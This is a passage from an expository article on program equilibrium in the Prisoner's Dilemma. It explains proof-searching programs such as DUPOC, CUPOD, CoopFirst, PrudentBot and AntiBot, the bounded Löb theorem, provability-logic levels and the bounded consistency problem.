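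Suppose Ψ has a short proof. A computer can check that proof line by line, and the proof system can represent the check, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a short proof. Ψ is the statement that both programs cooperate if Ψ has a short proof. Combining the two proofs therefore gives a somewhat longer proof that both programs cooperate. If this proof fits within k characters, the programs find it and cooperate.

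So if Ψ has a short proof, both programs cooperate. Ψ states exactly this conditional, so the reasoning so far proves Ψ. The length of this proof grows only slowly with k, because k enters mainly as a number to be written down. For large k, the proof therefore counts as short, and both programs cooperate.

### More computing power reverses both outcomes

With a tiny budget, the programs cannot write down the statement they are meant to prove, so both copies play their defaults. Above the threshold, both play the opposite of their defaults. Two step-limited simulators with equal budgets, however, play their defaults no matter how large those budgets are.

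| Two copies, equal budgets | Very small budget | Budget above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Simulator that defects by default | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CUPOD | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Simulator that cooperates by default | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The table uses the threshold for the proof-searching programs, since simulators have none. Unlike a simulation, a proof about a search does not have to repeat the search. Critch and colleagues' search function uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so even DUPOC(10) may have to check about 10^20 texts. But the proof of cooperation only has to show what DUPOC does if one of those texts is a valid proof.

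The theorem does not cover budgets between the tiny ones and those above the threshold. In this range, the outcome could in principle switch more than once as k grows, because each budget gives a different program and a different statement to prove.

Two copies of DUPOC above the threshold form a program equilibrium. To get more than 2, a player would have to defect while DUPOC cooperates, which soundness rules out. Two copies of CUPOD are not an equilibrium with a budget of ten characters, because a player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 instead of 2. They are not an equilibrium above the threshold either. CUPOD cooperates with CooperateBot at every budget, so a player who switches to CooperateBot gets 2 instead of 0.

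Critch's 2016 result also covers programs with different source code and unequal budgets, provided that both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates once it has proved that the other will. Unlike the copy-checker, these programs can cooperate despite small differences in their text.

An alphabetical search would be far too slow, but the theorem holds in whatever order a program tries the texts. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary retail computer. Duclaux and colleagues, who consider the full search impractical, prove what the programs do instead of running them.

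### Programs that look for proof of a condition

DUPOC and CUPOD look for a proof of what the opponent does. Critch and colleagues also designed two programs that look for a proof of an if–then statement about both players' actions.

- **CIMCIC(k)**, "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation", looks for a proof of "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.
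- **DIMCID(k)**, "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection", looks for a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, then the opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. In everyday speech, such a statement usually suggests that A would bring about B, but formal logic requires no such connection.

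No opponent can exploit CIMCIC, because CIMCIC cooperates only when it has proved that if it cooperates, its opponent will too.

Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate for large k, again because of the bounded Löb theorem, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that its cooperation would lead to the other's. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that both cooperate. Adding some fixed number c of characters turns it into a proof that if one copy cooperates, the other does too. The longer proof is within the k-character limit whenever k is at least 2c, so both copies find a proof and cooperate. The theorem also holds when its condition covers only proofs of up to k/2 characters, so the supposed proof exists. The same argument shows that DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate with each other.

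Critch and colleagues intended DIMCID to defect first against opponents that would exploit its cooperation. They gave its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. The answer looks obvious because CooperateBot never defects, so DIMCID should find no proof that its own cooperation leads to defection. But the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, then CooperateBot defects" is true if DIMCID defects, because its "if" part is then false.

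Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. They first rewrite the statement that DIMCID tries to prove, "If DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects", as the equivalent "DIMCID defects or the opponent defects". If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, one more step turns it into a proof of the "or" statement, since an "or" statement is true if either half is. DIMCID then finds a proof of that statement and defects.

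A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so DIMCID does defect. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's action. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID gets 3 and its opponent gets −1, rather than the 2 each reported in the 2022 paper. DIMCID still cooperates by default, but when k is above the threshold it never uses that default and behaves exactly like DefectBot.

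The same argument does not make CIMCIC cooperate with everyone. Proving that CIMCIC cooperates does not prove that its cooperation implies the opponent's, because the opponent might still defect.

The 2022 paper's other results about DIMCID are correct. DIMCID defects against itself, CUPOD and DefectBot, as a program that always defects would. The new theorem also settles the match between DUPOC and DIMCID, which the 2022 paper left open. DUPOC looks for a proof that DIMCID cooperates, but for large k DIMCID defects, so DUPOC finds no proof and defects too.

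### What the bounded theorem assumes

The argument with Ψ depends on how compactly proofs and numbers can be written in the proof system. Critch and colleagues assume that the system can express any computation and allows abbreviations within proofs. They also assume that the number of characters needed to write k grows like the logarithm of k, as it does in decimal notation but not when k is written as a row of k strokes.

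Critch and colleagues' strongest assumption is about proofs that check other proofs. Their argument includes a step from a proof of Ψ to a proof that Ψ has a proof, and they assume that the second proof is at most a constant number of times longer than the first. If it were much longer, the proof of cooperation might not fit into the budget, in which case the programs would never find it.

Duclaux and colleagues replaced these assumptions with a specific proof system and a theorem about it. The system is Peano Arithmetic plus two symbols for the actions. It writes numbers in binary and does not need abbreviations. They proved that in this system the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. This bound is weaker than the constant factor that Critch and colleagues assumed, but it is sufficient because the argument only involves proofs whose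 length grows like a power of the logarithm of k. For large enough k, even the 16th power of such a length is smaller than k.

The whole argument is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and about 96,000 of those lines deal with the length of proofs that check other proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the authors designed the definitions and statements. DUPOC's cooperation with its copy is now a theorem about a specific system, with no unproved assumption about efficiency.

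The threshold is still unknown. Critch and colleagues ask readers what CUPOD does against itself when k is 10^12, but the theorem does not establish whether 10^12 is large enough. The degree-16 bound is of little help at this scale because, even for a proof of only log₂ k symbols and ignoring constant factors, the 16th power of the length stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower, since this is only an upper bound on the length of the checking proofs.

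Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. With a bound that has explicit constants, someone writing a DUPOC would know what budget to choose. As a first step, Levine suggests recording the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate when they use a weak proof system.

### Advice to institutions

Critch and colleagues suggest that their results also apply to human institutions that can inspect one another, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. A CUPOD-like institution cooperates unless it becomes confident that the other side will defect. Two such institutions may be cooperating mainly because they do not understand each other well. If they then open up, each may conclude that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider changing from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies and culture before they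 reveal their inner workings.

They also sketch a document that two DUPOC-like institutions could sign. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a joint prediction that both will cooperate. Members of each institution read the document and conclude that the other side will cooperate. Their own policies then lead them to cooperate, which makes the prediction true. The document is not a contract and includes no way to enforce cooperation.

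The theorems support part of this advice. Above the threshold, two DUPOCs get 2 each and two CUPODs get 0 each. A DUPOC is also safe from exploitation at every budget, so an institution that behaved like one could avoid the sucker payoff without knowing where the threshold is.

But the theorems are about larger proof budgets, not greater transparency. DUPOC and CUPOD can read all of their opponent's code at every budget, and a larger budget changes the outcome only by letting them prove more about that code. Publishing an institution's rules does not make anyone better at working out their consequences, so two institutions that can read each other's rules may still analyze them too poorly to reach the threshold. Two CUPOD-like institutions would then keep getting 2 each, and two DUPOC-like institutions would get 0.

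The advice also produces mutual cooperation only if both institutions follow it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC defects against a CUPOD with the same budget, while CUPOD cooperates. An institution that changes its policies alone would therefore get 3 and leave the other with −1 until it changes too. This gives each institution a selfish reason to change.

Real institutions rarely reveal everything. Duclaux and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC that receives only probabilities about which program it faces. It cooperates if the programs that it can prove cooperative have a high enough total probability. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and the opponent has a 90 percent chance of being a cooperative program and a 10 percent chance of being DefectBot. DUPOC will cooperate, and it gets −1 if the opponent is DefectBot. Its protection against exploitation therefore does not extend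 to institutions that have only partial information about each other.

Institutions also may not reason in a way that the theorem covers. Critch and colleagues write that the results need not hold for agents that cannot treat their own chains of reasoning as objects and account for the resources needed to produce them. Their joint document omits the sentence Ψ and declares itself to be a correct prediction. Critch and colleagues conjecture that Löb's theorem can be proved in this more direct way, but in 2022 they left this as an open problem.

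They cite research on teachers' expectations of students and on currency crises as evidence that predictions can fulfill themselves in society. They also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who thought the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for this than some researchers had argued. He thought it was very hard to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future made inevitable.

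## Separating the default from the question the program asks

With large budgets, two copies of DUPOC get 2 each and two copies of CUPOD get 0 each. DUPOC and CUPOD have opposite defaults, but they also look for proofs of opposite statements. Either difference could explain the result, so it doesn't show that a program should defect when its search fails.

Changing only one of them does not give a useful comparison:

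| | Defects by default | Cooperates by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks for proof of cooperation** | DUPOC | Always cooperates |
| **Looks for proof of defection** | Always defects | CUPOD |

A program that cooperates whether or not it finds a proof of cooperation behaves like CooperateBot, only more slowly. A fair test of the default needs a program with two searches, one that can lead to cooperation and one that can lead to defection. The default then applies only when both searches fail.

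### Programs with two searches

CoopFirst is such a program. Its default, d, can be either action.

```
CoopFirst(d), with budget k, on reading an opponent's source code:
    search for a proof of "the opponent cooperates with this program"
    if the search finds a proof: cooperate
    search for a proof of "the opponent defects against this program"
    if the search finds a proof: defect
    otherwise: play d
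```

DefectFirst(d) runs the same searches in the opposite order. The derivations for these programs do not come from a published paper, so they appear here in full.

Two copies of CoopFirst(d) cooperate for the same reason as two copies of DUPOC. Suppose there is a proof of at most k characters that both copies cooperate. Each copy looks for a proof of cooperation first, so it finds one and cooperates without reaching the search for a proof of defection or the line containing d. The existence of such a proof would therefore imply that both copies cooperate, and by the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough.

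The same argument shows that two copies of DefectFirst(d) defect when k is large. A short proof that they defect would make both defect before they searched for anything else, so such a proof exists.

| Two copies, large budget | d = C | d = D |
|---|---|---|
| **CoopFirst** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **DefectFirst** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a large budget, the result of self-play depends on the order of the searches. The default determines the result only when the budget is too small for either search to succeed.

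DUPOC and CUPOD appear in this table under other names. CoopFirst(D) behaves as DUPOC because it defects whenever it has no proof of cooperation, whether or not it finds a proof of defection. DefectFirst(C) behaves as CUPOD because it cooperates whenever it has no proof of defection. DefectFirst(D) has the opposite default from CUPOD but fails against its copy in the same way, so CUPOD's failure comes from looking for a proof of defection first.

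The order of the searches matters, which is surprising because a sound system never proves both that an opponent cooperates and that it defects, so at most one search can succeed. But the outcome depends on what the system can prove about the programs, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. In CoopFirst, a proof of defection leads to defection only if there is no proof of cooperation. The system cannot rule out that both proofs exist, so it cannot complete the Löb argument for defection.

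The symmetry of the table follows from a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues. The axioms of their proof system treat the symbols for the two actions alike, so exchanging the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging C and D everywhere in both programs therefore exchanges the actions in the outcome too. The exchange turns CoopFirst(C) into DefectFirst(D), and CoopFirst(D) into DefectFirst(C).

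Duclaux and colleagues used this theorem to settle the match between DUPOC and CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument in 2022, but noticed that DUPOC and CUPOD are not perfect mirror images, because their proof checker still uses the original letters. A proof system with symmetric axioms removes this obstacle. When a program meets its mirror image, exchanging the letters is equivalent to exchanging the players, so the two programs must play opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates, at every budget. By the same reasoning, CoopFirst(C) cooperates with DefectFirst(D), which defects.

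Critch and colleagues also sketched CDEBot, a program that searches for proofs in a fixed order, for a game with a third action that is more tempting and more harmful than defection. CDEBot would cooperate if it found a proof of mutual cooperation, defect if it instead found a proof of mutual defection, and otherwise play the third action. They left its construction as an open problem because the search for mutual defection matters only if the search for mutual cooperation has failed, and it was unclear how to apply the bounded Löb theorem in that case. CoopFirst avoids this difficulty against a copy of itself because its first search succeeds.

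### Working out a match level by level

Two copies of CoopFirst with large budgets never reach their default, so comparing the defaults requires other opponents. The comparison is easier if the programs can search all proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), however long. Barasz and colleagues studied such programs and gave a method for working out what they would do.

The method applies to "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions against them and against certain simpler programs. DUPOC, CUPOD and CoopFirst are modal agents, but the copy-checker is not, because it responds to its opponent's text.

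The method uses provability logic, in which □A means that A has a proof. The main axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states it, is □(□A → A) → □A, a version of Löb's theorem. Each statement in this logic is true or false at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level, while "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings.

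Level 0 has no levels below it, so □A is true there for every A, even 0=1. It represents a hypothetical case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. Each higher level needs one more □ in front of 0=1 to make a true statement.

Löb's theorem is easy to see on these levels. Suppose A is true at a level whenever it is true at all lower levels. Then A is true at level 0, because there are no lower levels, so it is also true at level 1, and so on.

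The levels also correspond to increasingly strong proof systems. PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA proves a statement about two modal agents' actions if the statement is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true at level n and above. So if a program cooperates at every level from n upward, PA+n proves that it cooperates, and assuming the axioms of PA+n are true, it does. A program's actual action is therefore the one it keeps playing from some level onward.

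*Modal combat*, an introduction to these programs, points out that provability logic is decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it. Two of the people who wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also wrote a computer program that checked its results.

Barasz and colleagues did not consider CoopFirst, but its code translates directly into their notation. Let y be the statement that the opponent cooperates with it. CoopFirst(D) cooperates if □y is true. CoopFirst(C) cooperates if □y is true or if □(not y) is false, since it defects only when it has a proof of defection and no proof of cooperation. On the levels, this gives three rules:

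- **CoopFirst(D)**, like DUPOC, cooperates at a level if the opponent cooperates at *every* lower level.
- **CoopFirst(C)** cooperates at level 0. At any higher level, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates at *some* lower level.
- **CUPOD** defects at level 0. At any higher level, it follows the same rule as CoopFirst(C).

### Where the default changes the outcome

Against DefectBot, both versions of CoopFirst cooperate at level 0, where everything has a proof. DefectBot defects at every level, so both versions defect from level 1 onward, and every program gets 0. Against DUPOC, all the programs cooperate at level 0. At level 1 and every later level, each program has only cooperation at the levels below, so they all keep cooperating and each gets 2.

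The default makes a difference against CUPOD:

| Level | CoopFirst(C) | CUPOD | CoopFirst(D) | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | C | D |
| 1 | D | C | D | C |
| 2 | C | C | D | C |
| 3 and above | C | C | D | C |

CUPOD defects at level 0, so both versions of CoopFirst defect at level 1. CUPOD cooperates from level 1 onward because CoopFirst cooperated at level 0. CoopFirst(C) cooperates if CUPOD cooperated at any lower level, so it resumes cooperating at level 2. CoopFirst(D) cooperates only if CUPOD cooperated at every lower level, so it never resumes. The outcome is mutual cooperation if d=C. If d=D, CoopFirst gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1.

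CoopFirst(C) and CUPOD both cooperate by default here. Each program's column contains both actions, so PA cannot prove what either will do.

### Two opponents that no search can classify

Two simpler opponents show what each default can get wrong. Both look for a proof in PA that 0=1, which exists only if PA is inconsistent. InconsistencyBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise, while ConsistencyBot does the opposite. Since PA is consistent, InconsistencyBot always defects and ConsistencyBot always cooperates.

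PA can prove neither fact, because either proof would amount to a proof of its own consistency. It cannot prove the opposite either, because the opposite is false. Both of CoopFirst's searches therefore fail, and it plays d. The levels give the same answer:

| Level | InconsistencyBot | CoopFirst(C) against it | CoopFirst(D) against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 and above | D | C | D |

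| Level | ConsistencyBot | CoopFirst(C) against it | CoopFirst(D) against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | D |
| 2 and above | C | C | D |

CoopFirst(C) falsely cooperates with InconsistencyBot and gets −1. CoopFirst(D) falsely defects on ConsistencyBot, which lowers ConsistencyBot's payoff by three points but raises CoopFirst(D)'s by one, because ConsistencyBot would have cooperated anyway.

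False defection can also hurt the program that commits it. GuardedDUPOC, for example, defects if PA is inconsistent and otherwise cooperates only if PA+2 proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It defects at level 0 and cooperates at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 onward, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level from 2 upward.

CoopFirst(C) cooperates at level 0, defects at level 1 because GuardedDUPOC defected at level 0, and cooperates from level 2 onward. GuardedDUPOC therefore keeps cooperating, and both get 2. CoopFirst(D) defects from level 1 onward, so GuardedDUPOC defects from level 3 onward, and both get 0.

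The table lists the payoffs, with CoopFirst's first.

| Opponent | d = C | d = D |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CUPOD | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| InconsistencyBot | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| ConsistencyBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| GuardedDUPOC | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The cooperative default does better only against GuardedDUPOC, the one opponent here that cooperates with CoopFirst(C) but not with CoopFirst(D). It also makes mutual cooperation unstable, because two copies of CoopFirst(C) get 2 each, but a player who switches to InconsistencyBot gets 3, just as the slow defector does against a simulator that cooperates by default. Two copies of CoopFirst(D) are a program equilibrium because no opponent can exploit them.

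### Why a stronger proof system only moves the boundary

CoopFirst could search for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Since PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, it proves that InconsistencyBot defects and that ConsistencyBot cooperates. CoopFirst would then respond correctly to both, whatever its default.

But an opponent's programmer can make the same change. A new version of InconsistencyBot could cooperate only if PA+1 is inconsistent, so it would cooperate at levels 0 and 1 and defect from level 2 onward. PA+1 proves only what is true from level 1 onward, so it could not prove that this opponent defects, and CoopFirst(C) would get −1 again. A matching version of ConsistencyBot would defect at levels 0 and 1 and cooperate afterward, and CoopFirst(D) would wrongly defect against it. PA+2 can classify both new opponents, but not the versions that refer to PA+2, and the same problem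 recurs for each stronger theory in the sequence.

Barasz and colleagues point out that for some programs, none of the systems PA+n can prove what the program will do. An example is a program whose action depends on whether PA+ω, which combines the axioms of all these systems, is consistent.

They found a similar limit for opponents that respond to the other program. Their WaitFairBot has versions numbered by K, and predicting a version with a larger K requires a stronger proof system. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

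### PrudentBot's second search

CoopFirst's two searches both concern how the opponent treats CoopFirst. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, also considers how the opponent treats DefectBot. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

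The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second lets it defect on CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets 3 where DUPOC gets 2. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent cannot achieve this by considering only how the opponent treats it. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with DUPOC, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot, because DUPOC cooperates with the agent at every level, just as CooperateBot does.

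The second search needs PA+1 because DUPOC and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot only after failing to find a proof. At level 0, where everything has a proof, they cooperate with DefectBot, so PA cannot prove that they defect. They defect at every level from 1 onward, so PA+1 can prove it. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would defect against its own copy. A system stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk, since the first condition would still protect it.

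Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate by spreading the virus.

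Defecting on CooperateBot can still lower a program's payoff if other programs punish that defection. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot does not, so TrollBot defects against it.

### Which cooperative programs cooperate with one another

Players who want to cooperate may choose different designs. Oesterheld showed in the 2022 note that DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another and with their own copies. The result requires that ε be above 0 and at most 2/3, and that PrudentBot tolerate ε-grounded FairBot's occasional cooperation with DefectBot. The copy-checker defects against all four, and they defect in return, except when ε-grounded FairBot happens to cooperate without simulating.

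The proof for DUPOC and ε-grounded FairBot combines a proof search with a simulation:

1. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates unconditionally or copies DUPOC's action.
3. So a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA has such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

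CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against ε-grounded FairBot, this follows directly from the opponent's code, so the proof does not require Löb's theorem.

Every pair of these four programs is also a program equilibrium, because no opponent can get more than 2 on average against any of them. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that DUPOC and PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium, in which the players cannot improve on the outcome even by changing their programs together.

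CoopFirst(C) also cooperates with all four programs. The same kinds of argument apply, because in each match a proof that the opponent cooperates would make CoopFirst(C) cooperate. But none of these pairs is a program equilibrium, because the player facing CoopFirst(C) could switch to InconsistencyBot and get 3.

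## Why cooperation by default is hard for others to verify

The level method assumes that programs can search proofs of any length. Peano Arithmetic can then never prove that a search for one of its own proofs fails, because that would prove its own consistency. A search with a finite budget covers only finitely many candidate proofs, so when it fails, Peano Arithmetic can always establish this with a proof that checks each one. Another program can verify the failure this way only if that proof is short enough to find within its own budget.

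DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can prove. Critch and colleagues call such cooperation "legible" and point out that DUPOC does not cooperate with an opponent made of tangled code. A lenient program, meaning one that cooperates by default, can also be illegible in this sense, even if its code is short and tidy.

### Proving that a search succeeded or failed

If a program cooperates because its search found a proof, anyone can prove that it cooperates by writing down that proof and checking it line by line. When two copies of DUPOC(k) meet and k is large, this proof is far shorter than k characters, so the check fits into the budget too.

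If a program cooperates because its search for a proof found nothing, it has no proof to write down. To prove that the program cooperates, another program has to show that no text within the first program's budget is a valid proof of the statement it was looking for. A proof of this is called a failure certificate. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a certificate that listed every text of k characters would have 100^k entries, and no program with a similar budget could write it. Much shorter certificates exist, but they may still be too long.

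Defection by default is just as hard to prove as cooperation by default.

### A defector that a program with the same budget cannot expose

Duclaux and colleagues use a small program, AntiBot, to show that a failure certificate does not always fit into the budget of the search it describes. They run it against its own copy. A version for any opponent looks like this:

```
AntiBot(k), on reading an opponent's source code:
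    search all texts of at most k characters for a proof of
        "AntiBot(k) defects against this opponent"
    if the search finds a proof: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

1. Suppose the search finds a proof. Because the proof system is sound, AntiBot defects. But its code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof. This is impossible, so the search fails.
2. AntiBot therefore defects, against every opponent and at every budget.
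3. The statement that AntiBot defects is true, but by step 1 it has no proof of at most k characters.

If programs could always prove a search's failure within that search's length limit, the statement in step 3 would have a proof of at most k characters. So at least some failures require a longer proof than the search's limit allows.

AntiBot(k) exploits CUPOD(k). Both search for a proof of the same statement with the same budget, and neither finds one, so CUPOD cooperates by default and gets −1, while AntiBot defects and gets 3. AntiBot always defects, just as DefectBot does, and CUPOD defects against DefectBot once CUPOD's budget is large enough. But AntiBot defects because its search fails, and CUPOD cannot prove within the same budget that it fails. Raising both budgets together doesn't help. AntiBot, a finite counterpart of InconsistencyBot, also exploits CUPOD if its budget is larger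 than CUPOD's.

### How long a failure certificate has to be

A proof system that contains a contradiction proves every statement, so a proof that some search finds nothing also proves that the system has no contradiction short enough for that search to have used. This connects failure certificates to an older question in logic about the statement Con(n), which says that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. Peano Arithmetic proves Con(n) for each particular n, since this is a finite check, but the proof may be long.

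Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, recounts that the logician Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long the shortest proof of Con(n) is. Friedman showed that it has at least n^c characters for some constant c above 0, and asked whether a polynomial in n is enough. Pudlák proved that it is for Peano Arithmetic and other systems. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the statement Con(n) itself needs only about log n characters, so even Friedman's lower bound is exponential in the length of the statement.

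The lower bound comes from a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most n characters", but the statement that AntiBot defects would also work. If AntiBot(k) found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and the system could prove this by checking the proof AntiBot found. The system would then prove both that AntiBot defects and that it cooperates, a contradiction of some length m. So Con(m) implies that AntiBot defects. Since no proof that AntiBot defects fits into k characters, Con(m) cannot have a proof much shorter than k.

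The bound is stronger when the check is shorter. With the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved, m could be about k^16, and the argument shows only that Con(n) needs about n^(1/16) characters. Pudlák obtained n/(log n)², up to a constant factor, for a proof system with a convenient rule for naming objects. Ignoring the constant, that is roughly 2,500 when n is one million.

Pudlák's upper bound uses one argument to cover exponentially many texts instead of checking each in turn, and the argument's length grows only polynomially. A proof of at most n characters contains only formulas of at most n characters. Peano Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can for formulas of limited complexity. It can then show that the axioms are true and that each rule leads from true formulas to true ones. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so none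 is a contradiction.

For two programs with equal budgets, the important question is whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer. The known lower bounds are below n, while the polynomial upper bound may be far above it. Pudlák gives a linear upper bound for systems with finitely many axioms, but Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many. Even a linear bound might not be enough, since a proof of 3n characters would not fit into a budget of n. Because constant factors matter, the answer could depend on details such as how the system counts proof length.

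The strength of the proof system matters more. PA+1 has the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom, so it can prove Con(n) for Peano Arithmetic in about log n characters by substituting n into that axiom. A DUPOC that searched in PA+1 could certify many failed searches in Peano Arithmetic with a tiny part of its budget.

The reverse task appears to be much harder. Pudlák conjectures that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for any system strong enough to prove the first system's consistency. Proving this would also prove P≠NP, the claim that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If the conjecture is true, an opponent limited to Peano Arithmetic would find it very hard to verify a lenient program that searches in PA+1. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a similar difficulty for a skeptic who trusts only a weak system,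 because any proof in that system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that polynomial-length proofs remain possible when the stronger system adds only a weakened consistency axiom to Peano Arithmetic.

### A cooperator that DUPOC may not recognize

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD:

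```
CupodTrollBot(k), on reading an opponent's source code:
    search all texts of at most k characters for a proof of
        "the opponent's program is CUPOD(k)"
    if the search finds a proof: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot plays against DUPOC(k). The statement "DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k)" is false, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof of it at any budget and cooperates. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot does cooperate, but only because its own search fails, so DUPOC(k) needs a failure certificate for a search of budget k and has at most k characters to write it in.

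If no certificate fits, DUPOC defects by default and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. If one fits, DUPOC finds it, both programs cooperate, and each gets 2. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if a certificate fits, Peano Arithmetic with their two action symbols added would also have a proof of Con(n) only slightly longer than n, for n just below k. Anyone who showed that DUPOC cooperates here would have solved the bounded consistency problem.

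Duclaux and colleagues report such matches as if no certificate fits, and they say this is a convention. The convention agrees with the level method, in which DUPOC defects on CupodTrollBot because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. That agreement is weak evidence about finite budgets, since Peano Arithmetic does prove Con(n) for every particular n.

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with its own copy. The other nine depend on whether a failure certificate fits, and all nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, which cooperate only when they find a proof.

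CupodTrollBot's programmer could avoid the problem by making the program compare the two texts directly instead of searching for a proof that they are the same. CupodTrollBot would treat DUPOC exactly as before, but a short proof of its cooperation could follow the comparison to the first character that differs. With a large enough budget, DUPOC would find that proof and cooperate. The programmer has a good reason to make the change, because CupodTrollBot loses three points and DUPOC gains one when DUPOC falsely defects.

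### DUPOC against CUPOD

CUPOD also cooperates by default with DUPOC, but this outcome does not depend on an open question. Swapping the letters C and D turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions. Soundness rules out DUPOC cooperating while CUPOD defects, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1 at every budget. For the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, this settles a problem that Critch and colleagues left open in 2022.

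In the system Duclaux and colleagues built, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither action symbol, so the exchange leaves them unchanged. Under the only other axiom, one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. The system includes this axiom in both orders, so the exchange turns one version into the other.

Program names cause a further difficulty because the proof system refers to programs by number, and exchanging the action symbols does not change a number. A sentence about program 4,711 would still be about program 4,711 after the exchange, even if the argument required it to be about that program's mirror image. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by naming each program with an expression that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging them turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k). The proof relies on this naming and on the symmetric axiom,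 so it does not automatically carry over to a system that fixes C as 0 and D as 1.

In this match, CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k characters, so both searches fail.

Swapping C and D in AntiBot also gives a mirror-image program, which cooperates exactly when it cannot prove that it will cooperate. This program cooperates with everyone. Since CUPOD(k) always cooperates with AntiBot(k), the same swap shows that DUPOC(k) always defects against the mirror image. DUPOC therefore wrongly defects against some unconditional cooperators, whatever the answer to the bounded consistency problem.

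### CUPOD against CIMCIC

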